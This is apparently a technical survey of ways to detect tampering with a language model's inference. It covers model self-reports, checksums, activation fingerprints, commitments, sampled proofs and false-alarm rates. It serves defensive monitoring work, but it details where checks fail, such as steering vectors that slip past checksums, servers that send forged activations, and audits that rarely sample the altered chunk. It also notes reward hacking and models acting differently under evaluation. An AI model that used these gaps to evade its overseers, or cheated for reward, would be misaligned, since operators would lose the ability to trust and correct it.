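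Using restarts as an alarm would have produced no false positives on these questions, but it would have missed more than nine in ten steered answers. It also works only when the steering pushes the text visibly off-topic. A second model reading the output could do the same job without being steered itself.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Lindsey set four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. The model must not have inferred it from its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from an impulse to say a word such as "love". He acknowledged that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

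Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may just be detecting that something is odd. In Lindsey's test, the unusual runs are always the ones with an injection, so a model that detects only oddness would give the same answers as one that detects injections. They added a third kind of run, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both passed Lindsey's version of the test, but both often described these prompt-only runs as injections too. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two apart.

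Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal state and isn't a direct translation of it. Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. Whichever side is right, Singh and colleagues' result matters for integrity checks, because a model that confuses a strange prompt with an edited activation has the same weakness as a statistical check.

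Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied stricter controls. He gave eight open models ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their computation, and asked whether anything had changed. He compared their answers with three controls:

- In sham runs, he asked the same questions but altered nothing. A model that always says yes gains nothing from this comparison.
- In other runs, he made a random change intended to disturb the output just as much. A model that notices only general damage does no better on the real change than on the random one.
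- A separate copy of the model saw only the visible text. If it does as well as the altered model, the text alone could explain the answers.

No model passed even the first comparison, which tested whether it could tell a real change from none. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, no better than guessing. Ferrara calculated that any real advantage was too small to be useful. He matched the random changes well for only one model, but this hardly affects the conclusion, since the models had already failed the first comparison.

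The models' activations contained information about the change. A linear probe on the altered layer detected it with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and probes a few layers later made no errors on the 48 test examples. Ferrara also trained one of the models to report this kind of change, and it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, so the test could detect this ability in a model that had it.

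One model not trained for this task, Qwen2.5-7B, always answered that its activations had not changed, but it was less confident when they had. Its confidence separated real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647, which is better than chance but too weak to use as an alarm.

Ferrara's result shows that the successes with Claude and the largest open models may not carry over to smaller models and other kinds of tampering. It doesn't contradict those successes, because his models had at most 15 billion parameters and he did not inject concept vectors.

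Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B by adding a vector four times as long as a typical state. The released base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, and a linear probe did so 99.1% of the time. Very early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

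A large change to a model's activations leaves a trace that is easy to detect almost anywhere in the network. A model can learn to report this trace without any wider knowledge of its own computation, so doing so is little reason to expect it to report subtler changes.

### Relying on a report from the tampered system

Control-flow integrity assumes that the attacker can't modify the registers that the check uses. A model's report on its own activations has no such protection, because the layers that produce it work on the altered state. The experiments with gates and attention heads show that the answer depends on activations that can be changed like any others. Someone who controls the inference server could also replace the model's reply.

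A "no" is therefore weak evidence that a run was not tampered with, especially since the best Claude models in Lindsey's tests failed on about four fifths of injections. A "yes" can be more informative, but only if the model rarely answers yes in normal runs, and how often it does so can depend on small details of the question. Zou and colleagues labelled their ten positions with digits, letters or words, in order or shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change in 30% of normal runs when the digits were in order and in about 87% when they were shuffled.

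An operator would also have to ask the model about tampering, because an everyday conversation about cooking or tax doesn't mention injected thoughts. Adding that question to every request would change the run that the operator wants to check. The operator could in principle ask afterwards. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which the steering stopped before the question, so the model had to rely on stored activations from earlier in the conversation. The model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

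A model that notices steering could also cause problems when the steering is authorised. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model's resistance to steering could interfere with operators' use of it for safety. Fonseca Rivera and Africa raise a similar concern that a model might behave differently during a safety evaluation if it can tell when researchers are steering it.

A probe avoids several of these difficulties. It needs no question in the prompt and no change to the model's weights. In experiments by Ferrara and by Rubin and colleagues, probes recovered the change more reliably than the untrained models reported it. A probe can also run on a separate machine, out of reach of someone who has altered the model. But it must get the activations from the server it is checking, and a compromised server could send false ones.

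## Can the computation be verified by checksum or by repeating it?

An exact check tests whether a run's arithmetic was correct, while statistical checks and self-reports can show only that the run looks unusual. One exact check is to repeat the whole forward pass on trusted equipment. Another is a checksum, which tests a single step with much less computation.

### A checksum on a matrix product

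Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying activations by matrices of weights. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, proposed encoding the data in such operations so that errors in the result become visible. Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input (5, 6):

- The first output is 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17.
- The second output is 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39.
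- The columns of the matrix add up to 4 and 6.
- The checksum is 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56.

The outputs should add up to the checksum, and 17 + 39 is 56. If a fault changes the 17 to 25, the outputs add up to 64, which doesn't match the checksum. Calculating the checksum takes about as much work as one extra row of the matrix, which is a small addition because real weight matrices have thousands of rows.

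However, the checksum detects errors only in the multiplication. Suppose someone adds 2 to the first input number before it runs, making the input (7, 6). The outputs are then 19 and 45, which add up to 64, and the checksum is also 4 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 64. The totals match because both use the altered input. An edited weight goes undetected for the same reason if the column sums come from the edited matrix.

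A vector added after the check also goes undetected, because the next operation's checksum is correct for the altered input. Steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream between multiplications, so every checksum in a network could pass while someone steers it.

### Rounding hides small errors

The two totals rarely agree exactly on a real processor, because it adds rounded numbers in a different order for each, so the check needs a tolerance. A classical rule bases the tolerance on K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of one rounding error. The rule works only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, which is too large for the rule to give a usable tolerance.

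Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding error instead. On one type of graphics processor, Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications of random matrices and recorded nearly 80 million differences between the two totals, one for each row of output. The largest differences gave a basis for extrapolating to a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped one bit in the output of each of 1,000 further multiplications:

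| Flipped bit | What it affects | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Whether the number is positive or negative | 156 of 200 |
| Upper exponent | The number's scale, by a large factor | 166 of 200 |
| Lower exponent | The number's scale, by a smaller factor | 138 of 200 |
| Upper mantissa | The leading digits | 10 of 200 |
| Lower mantissa | The last digits | 0 of 200 |

In a sample of the lower mantissa flips, the affected number changed by 0.4–3.1%. The check still missed the change in all 600 tests that flipped two or four of these bits at once. It caught 76% of exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data.

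Real faults may be harder to catch than this. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Jeffrey Ma and colleagues examined 15 production machines known to be unhealthy. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, checksums failed to detect the corruption on 14 of them.

### Checksums in working language models

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) found that checksums added about 6–13% to the running time of three Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. This figure doesn't include the work of setting the tolerance.

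The team also tried a check that uses fewer resources. An output of a matrix product cannot be larger than the length of the matrix row multiplied by the length of the input. In the example above, the limits are √5 × √61 ≈ 17.5 for the first output and 5 × √61 ≈ 39.1 for the second. The check would catch a wrong first output of 25 but miss a wrong first output of 12. A practical version can save memory by using the largest limit for every output, but it would then miss the 25 as well.

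Altenbernd and colleagues tested this lenient limit by flipping between 1 and 256 bits in the output of one layer, in four models without experts. On average, the limit kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults and added less than 5% to the running time. Most of the faults didn't change the model's text. The detected faults that did change it tended to involve exponent bits, where a flip can make a number enormous. Neither check raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs.

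The size limit did much worse on the routers of a mixture-of-experts model, where it kept only 55% of the checksum's detection ability. Small errors, which a size limit misses, matter more there. Neither check covered the multiplications inside the attention calculation, because the software combines them with other steps in a single routine.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies checksums only to selected layers, because checksums add memory reads, which already take up much of a language model's running time. Later layers also correct some errors without checksums, so not every layer needs them.

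### Checking a model by its power consumption

A processor's power consumption depends on the numbers it is working with, so a changed model should draw power in a slightly different pattern. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, used this to check small neural networks on a microcontroller, a simple processor of the kind found in sensors and medical devices. The user needs no access to the weights. Michscan works in five steps:

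1. Before deployment, run the known good model 500 times on one fixed test input and record the power consumption.
2. Filter out everything except the frequency that varies with the computation.
3. Pick one recording as a template and measure how closely the other 499 resemble it.
4. During use, run the same test input five more times and compare these recordings with the template.
5. Raise an alarm if a statistical test finds the new similarities too different from the old ones to be chance.

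Paul and Zuzak tested four models and three ways of altering the weights, with 100 altered versions for each combination. With five runs per check, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered versions and raised no false alarms in 400 tests of unaltered models. With three runs, it detected only 9–27% of the versions with flipped bits and correctly passed only 23–74% of the unaltered ones, depending on the model.

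An alarm doesn't prove that someone changed the model, since a failing component or a change in the surroundings can also shift the power consumption. Michscan also tests the device on a chosen input, not on the run that produced a particular answer, so it could detect a lasting change to the weights but not a vector that someone adds only during other runs. Paul and Zuzak did not test language models or edited activations, and measurements would be much noisier on a server that handles many requests at once.

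### Repeating the forward pass

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can repeat the forward pass and compare the results, but comparing only the replies doesn't work well. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times. The model always chose the most likely next token, but rounding differences still produced 80 different replies.

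The verifier can avoid this problem by running the prompt and the provider's finished reply through its own copy of the model, so that both runs process the same tokens. This is also faster than generating the reply again, because a model can often process existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues developed, compares activations in compressed form:

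1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same projection matrix, P. It turns an activation vector with thousands of numbers into a vector with only a few, such as 2, 8 or 32.
2. While generating the reply, the provider multiplies the activation vector a for each token by P and sends the result, Pa, as a fingerprint.
3. The verifier runs the same text through its trusted copy, which gives its own activation vector â, and calculates Pâ.
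4. The verifier measures the distance between the two fingerprints, ‖Pa − Pâ‖.
5. It averages the distances over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

Random projections approximately preserve distances, so two activation vectors that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.

In the toy network, P could be the single row (0.6, 0.8). The normal run's final vector is (2, 4), so its fingerprint is 4.4. An untampered run with some rounding error might end at (2.01, 3.99), with a fingerprint of 4.398. The steered run ends at (3, 2), with a fingerprint of 3.4, so a threshold of 0.05 would easily separate it from the untampered run.

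This method also catches the case that the statistical check missed. Patching both numbers after layer 1 gave the state (4, 9), which is normal for a different input. The final vector is then (10, 9) and the fingerprint is 13.2, but the actual input should give 4.4. The verifier computes the expected fingerprint from the actual text and its own copy of the weights, so the check doesn't depend on what activations usually look like.

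Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models. To imitate a provider saving money, they stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16. Activation-DiFR detected this with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens, measured at false positive rates of up to 1%. A subtler change, compressing the stored attention data to 8 bits, took up to 16–20 tokens to detect in the noisiest model.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's detection performance while sending 25–75% less data. When the provider and the verifier used the same type of processor, the provider could send fingerprints for only some of the tokens, which reduced the average to less than half a byte per token.

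None of these tests involved steering. Strong steering may well be easier to detect than 4-bit weights, but no published detection rate confirms this. If the operator has approved some steering, the verifier would have to add the same vector in its own run, or every approved run would look like tampering.

### A match does not show who chose the words

A matching fingerprint shows that the text and activations are consistent with a forward pass of the right model, but not that the model sampled the text. The model produces activations for any text it reads, including text written by a person, a cheaper model or a steered copy, and those activations will match the verifier's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore describes such fingerprints as proofs of reconstructability rather than of authentic generation.

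Fingerprints can therefore expose steering only if they come from the same forward passes that produced the reply. That assumption is reasonable when checking for accidental faults, but not when the attacker controls the server that sends the fingerprints.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, checks the tokens in the provider's reply. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can work out which token its trusted copy of the model would have picked next, then measure how much higher the copy scored that token than the one in the reply. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly.

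Token-DiFR requires no fingerprints, but it needs much more text. It took about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and often 1,000 to 5,000 to detect the compressed attention data. If steering changes a reply, some of its tokens should differ from the trusted copy's choices, so Token-DiFR may be the better test of whether steering affected the text, though this is also untested.

Both methods require the model's weights, so customers can check a provider's computation if the model is open, but only the provider or a trusted auditor can check it if the model is closed.

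### Fixing the record before the inspection

A provider that knows what a verifier will inspect can compute only that part correctly. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, describes this weakness in an earlier scheme, SVIP, in which the request for a measurement of the model's activations comes only after the user has the reply. The provider can then take the measurement from the advertised model even if a cheaper one generated the reply.

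A commitment addresses this by fixing the record first. The usual tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. If the data change, the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. A provider with records A, B, C and D can commit to all four by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the two results together into a single code called the root.

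The provider publishes the root along with the reply. If the verifier then asks for C, the provider sends C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier can recalculate the root from these without the other records, and if C was changed, the result won't match the published root.

Liu's records come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that converts an activation vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, the provider stores the 32 most active features at one published layer. After the provider publishes the root, the verifier chooses random tokens and asks for their records. It compares them with a public library of 96 probes, which lists the features that the real model activates on known prompts and how strongly it activates them. The verifier rejects the records if the average difference is large.

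Liu tested this with three models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the threshold was 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest samples, which leaves some uncertainty about the false positive rate. Seven ordinary substitutes all scored at least 12 times the threshold. Commitment added 18.5% to the running time when the server handled one request at a time, but no more than 2.1% when it handled 32 together. Liu also tested providers who tried to imitate the record, but did not test steering.

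The root fixes the record, but it doesn't prove that the record came from the computation that produced the reply. Liu's answer is partly economic. To produce a convincing record, a provider would have to run the advertised model anyway, at about 97% of the cost of honest service, so substituting another model would save almost nothing. This should deter a provider that wants to save money, but it is a much weaker defense against someone who wants to change the model's output and is willing to pay for a second forward pass.

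### Checking a sample of the steps

A verifier can also have the provider commit to the activations at every layer, then check whether each layer's output follows from its input. In the steered toy run, the step from (1, 2) to (3, 2) would fail this check, but layer 2 would pass.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of commitment, which represents the activations as a polynomial in several variables. After receiving the commitment, the verifier selects some layers, favouring those whose errors affect the output most. It then recalculates selected numbers from the model's weights and the committed inputs, without repeating the whole forward pass.

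For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the method added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to a computation that took about 10 seconds on the provider's side. The verifier needed another 12 milliseconds and no graphics processor. The method detected 96% of the attacks in the main comparison, while TOPLOC detected 83%.

Of these schemes, this one comes closest to a test of steering, because the attacks that Baser and colleagues consider include noise added to weights or activations. In their tests with injected noise, the new method's detection accuracy was 12% better than TOPLOC's. But a steering vector has a chosen direction, unlike noise, and may be added at only one layer, whereas the noise in one of their experiments affected half of the layers. The verifier can miss a change in a layer it never selects, or a change small enough to fall within its rounding tolerance.

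*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) replaces this recalculation with cryptographic proofs. Its method, sampled layerwise proofs, divides the forward pass into chunks, each about half a layer long. The provider commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. It must then prove the chunks that handle the prompt and the final answer, plus a random selection of the others. That selection must come from outside the provider, after the commitment.

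For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds. Proving seven of them took 277 seconds, 22% as long, including the time to commit to all the boundaries. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the provider proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and verification took 46 seconds.

Checking a small random sample will probably miss a single bad chunk. In the 70-billion-parameter test, the provider proved the two compulsory chunks and three drawn at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 was bad, the chance of drawing it was 3/161, or 1.9%. Drawing 20 chunks would raise that chance to 12.4%. If eight of the 161 were bad, 20 draws would have a 66.3% chance of including at least one of them.

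Steering with one vector is close to the worst case for this kind of sampling, because adding the vector at one boundary makes only the chunk before it bad. If this happened in many runs, each with its own random draw of three chunks, an even chance of finding it would take 37 audits, and a 95% chance would take 160.

The proof also concerns a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. For TinyLlama, this version and the ordinary one had the same most likely next token in about 85% of positions. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model ran correctly, or even that it would have given the same answer.

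### Auditing a sample of the requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by checking only a few requests. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and the provider does not learn which ones need proofs until it has answered them.

While generating a reply, the provider commits to the scores it uses to choose each token. If the auditor selects that reply, the provider proves how far those scores are from the ones a full-precision copy of the model would give after the same preceding tokens. The scores don't have to match exactly, because rounding alone causes small differences, which are smaller than those caused by a different model or compressed weights.

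Even a weak test can expose a provider that cheats often. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of the bad replies, with no false alarms. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and 3,000 audits together have about a 95% chance. For a large service, proving 3,000 requests adds little to its total computation, and Guo and colleagues report an overhead of about 1%.

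They assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money or overcharge and cheats on at least 10% of requests. These assumptions are reasonable for model substitution but not for an insider who steers a single conversation. If the auditor never selects that conversation, the proof system cannot detect the tampering.

### Proving everything, or trusting the processor

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole computation without revealing private data such as the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite figures for zkLLM, which produces such proofs. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 more for the proofs. Guo and colleagues say that such systems require whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on current graphics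 processors.

Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. It can produce a signed statement of which software it is running. If that software has been changed to add a steering vector, the statement should not match the approved version, provided the manufacturer's protection works as intended. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 processors, but note that only certain NVIDIA hardware has this protection and that providers using other chips would need costly redesigns.

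The costs below come from different models and machines, so they show only the rough scale of each method:

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 6–13% more running time | Each protected multiplication | The output matches the input and weights, within rounding |
| Activation-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | A second forward pass for each checked text | The computation up to the fingerprint | The fingerprint is consistent with the text and the right model |
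| SAE records (Liu) | Up to 2.1% with 32 requests at a time | One layer, at random tokens | The record statistically resembles the right model's |
| *TensorCommitments* (Baser and colleagues) | 0.97% for the provider, 0.12% for the verifier | Sampled numbers in selected layers | The sampled steps are correct, within a tolerance |
| *IMMACULATE* (Guo and colleagues) | About 1% | A random sample of requests | The provider is unlikely to be cheating often |
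| Sampled layerwise proofs (Lim and Yong) | 277 seconds for 7 of 47 chunks of a small model | The proved chunks | Cryptographic proof of those chunks only |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | 803 seconds per forward pass, plus commitments | The whole forward pass | Cryptographic proof of the whole-number version |
| Trusted hardware | About 20% | Everything inside the protected area | The approved software ran, if the hardware is secure |

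The methods that add only 1 or 2% overhead check a small part of the computation or a small share of the requests. They are suited to detecting faults and substitutions that recur across many runs. To check a single important reply, the verifier can instead repeat the forward pass for that reply. This takes far less computation than a full proof, but the verifier then needs another way to establish that the model wrote the text.

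## What do false alarms cost?

An operator who checks every request has to respond to every alarm. Tampering is presumably rare, while a large service handles millions of legitimate requests, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Ten tampered requests in a million

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, someone tampers with 10 of them, and the check has a detection rate of 90%. On average, it catches 9 of the 10. The other 999,990 requests are honest, and the number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

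| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Here, a false positive rate of 1% produces more than 1,100 false alarms for every true one, though it would be respectable in most of the tests described so far. Checking one day's alarms at five minutes each would take a person over 800 hours. NIC's false positive rate on ImageNet, at least 7.2%, would produce at least 72,000 false alarms a day.

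The last column comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of requests that someone has tampered with, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Since p is only 0.00001 here, the false alarm rate f must be about that small too for half the alarms to be true. Raising the detection rate d from 90% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds one true alarm a day and leaves all the false ones.

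People often judge an alarm only by the test's accuracy and overlook p, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed how this applies to software that looks for break-ins in a computer system's logs. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them affected by break-ins. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of the alarms would be true. If the software detected only 70% of the affected records, at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would be true.

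Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He took his evidence from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had done such studies in computer security.

The operator also learns little when the check raises no alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 990,000 requests raise no alarm, and only one of them has been tampered with. But 99.999% of all requests were untampered to begin with, so the absence of an alarm barely raises the probability that a request is untampered.

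The figure of 10 is invented, and a real operator wouldn't know the true number. If an insider altered only one conversation a month, even a false positive rate of 0.001% would produce about 300 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

### What "no false positives" proves

Several of the tests in earlier sections had no false positives at all, but most of them used few honest runs. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that n independent honest runs all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

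upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a check raises no alarms in n untampered runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is close to 3 divided by n when n is large. Any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one alarm in those runs.

Lederman and Mahowald asked one model about injected thoughts in 30 normal runs and a second model in 50, and Liu scored 112 honest samples of activation records. None of these tests produced a false positive.

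| Honest runs, no alarms | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False alarms per million requests at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 112 | 2.6% | 26,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rates may be far below these limits, but these samples are too small to show it. To support the 0.001% rate in the worked case, a researcher would need about 300,000 untampered runs with no alarms.

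The calculation also assumes that the honest runs resemble those the check will be used on, which can easily be false. Liu originally set the threshold at 1.13, the highest score among 64 honest samples. Adding 48 samples that used different processor routines raised the highest honest score to 1.509, so at least one honest run would have set off an alarm at the original threshold. A larger sample would not have fixed this if every run had used the same routines.

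### Checking every token and every layer

The false positive rate that matters to an operator is usually the rate per request. A check that tests many tokens or layers gets many chances to be wrong about the same request. If each of k independent tests has a false positive rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For a reply of 500 tokens from a model with 40 layers:

| Tests per request | Each test wrong 0.1% of the time | Each test wrong 0.001% of the time |
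|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 500 (every token at one layer) | 39% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 (every token at every layer) | nearly 100% | 18% |

To keep the rate per request at 0.001% with 20,000 independent tests, each could be wrong only about once in two billion times.

Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring tokens and layers are similar. Liu measured a correlation of 0.88 between checks within the same session, which kept the combined false positive rate well below the sum of the individual rates. But a check that works well on short texts can still raise too many false alarms on long ones.

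In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe, which based its score on the highest token values, flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Another probe, which averaged over all the tokens, flagged 0.5% of those long prompts but missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short request barely changes an average over so much text.

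As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. After training only on shorter texts, it flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts and missed 3.03% of attacks in long prompts.

### Honest runs that look wrong

Some false alarms come from unusual but honest inputs. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless prompts about security, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Probes for prompt injection, or planted instructions, can have much higher false-alarm rates. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 80% of one kind of harmless look-alike and 98% of another. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11% in applications that the training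 data covered.

Changing the processor or number format can also cause false alarms, because it changes the rounding errors that a check has to tolerate. Updating the model is a bigger problem, because new weights can shift every activation. The operator then has to rebuild the statistical description of normal runs, and an exact check that still uses the old weights could flag nearly every request.

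The operator's own steering can set off alarms too, so staff need an up-to-date list of approved vectors to compare them with.

Alarms from updates and new hardware also tend to arrive in bursts. A check might raise ten alarms a day for months and then thousands in one morning, after an engineer installs a different type of processor. An operator who staffed for the average rate would have too few people to review them and could easily overlook a real attack that day.

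### A threshold that depends on the sample

The choice of threshold can itself be unreliable. One example is AMS, a scanner that runs test prompts through a model and examines the activations to detect changes to the model's safety training, including edits to the weights. Safety training tends to separate the activations for harmful content from those for harmless content, so AMS measures that separation in standard deviations and passes the model if the separation is large enough.

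*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested AMS on 14 models, some with their safety training intact and others without it. The researchers set the threshold using 13 models, classified the one left out, and repeated this for each model. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%.

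They also resampled the test data to see how much each score depended on the particular examples. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, which is wide given that the scores they report for altered models range only from 0.5 to 5.45. Many of the resampled scores crossed the threshold, so the same model could pass with one set of examples and fail with another.

One altered model would have passed anyway, with a separation of 5.45 standard deviations and an intact refusal direction, even though it complied with 97% of harmful requests. The researchers conclude that a scanner using only activations cannot detect this kind of change. Raising the threshold enough to reject this model would also reject every model with a lower score, including any healthy ones.

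### What large-scale monitors achieve

Companies now run activation monitors on real traffic or test them at that scale. These monitors detect behaviour such as helping with a cyberattack, not tampering, so their detection rates don't show how often they would catch a steering vector. Their false positive rates and running costs are more useful here, because any check that reads activations on a busy server runs under similar conditions.

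Google's deployed monitors draw on the work by Kramár and colleagues on Gemini probes. The researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would mean 7,000 false alarms per million prompts. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

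Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They set its threshold per session, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt someone's work, and aimed to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their main test. Its false positive rate varied about tenfold with the type of traffic:

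| Harmless traffic | Number tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the main test | 3,454 | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.56% |
| Cybersecurity requests | 750 | 5.73% |

A stricter threshold reduced the last two figures to 0.09% and 2.00%, but it also reduced the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that the probe caught from 78.7% to 67.6%. A language model that read the text of the 3,217 coding sessions flagged none of them. Alfano and colleagues put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.12%, so there could still be up to 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

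Running the probe slowed the model a little. When the probe shared the four graphics processors that served the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 users at once, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. Both drawbacks are easier to accept than the damage from training a model to report steering. One Gemma model trained this way lost most of its ability at school-level maths, which affected every request, whether or not there was an alarm.

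*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model cheats on a task to get a reward, for instance by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the cheating model's written reasoning.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for these probes than for a tampering check. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. If half of all runs involve cheating, about 99% of alarms would be correct for a probe with the worked case's 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate. With the same rates and 10 tampered requests in a million, fewer than one in a thousand alarms would be correct.

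Anthropic also uses monitors that depend on a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that tools for translating this activity into text were becoming the basis of the company's production monitors, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses these monitors partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text may reveal less than it used to.

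### Stop, log or recompute

The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the response to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions automated safeguards and human review as responses to an alarm from a monitoring system.

Stopping the run is the quickest response to an alarm. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live models. In one example, a probe for insults gave an abusive prompt a score of 0.991, far above the threshold of 0.5, and the software stopped the reply after one token. If a probe detected tampering, stopping the run would keep the altered answer from reaching anyone. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it would also cut off about 10,000 honest users a day in the worked case.

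Logging an alarm without blocking the answer spares users the disruption of false alarms, but it also lets altered answers through. It makes most sense for problems that recur. A faulty processor might set off hundreds of alarms, and the pattern could be obvious even if nobody could tell which individual alarms were true. Logging is less useful against an insider who alters one conversation, because that leaves only a single entry among thousands.

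Recomputing a flagged request on trusted equipment gives the alarm a second opinion. Doing this for every request would be expensive, but a cheap first check can limit it to the flagged ones. Suppose the recomputation detects 99% of the tampered runs it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones:

| Step | Requests it handles | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 1,000,000 | 9 | about 10,000 |
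| Recomputation | about 10,000 | 8.9 | about 10 |

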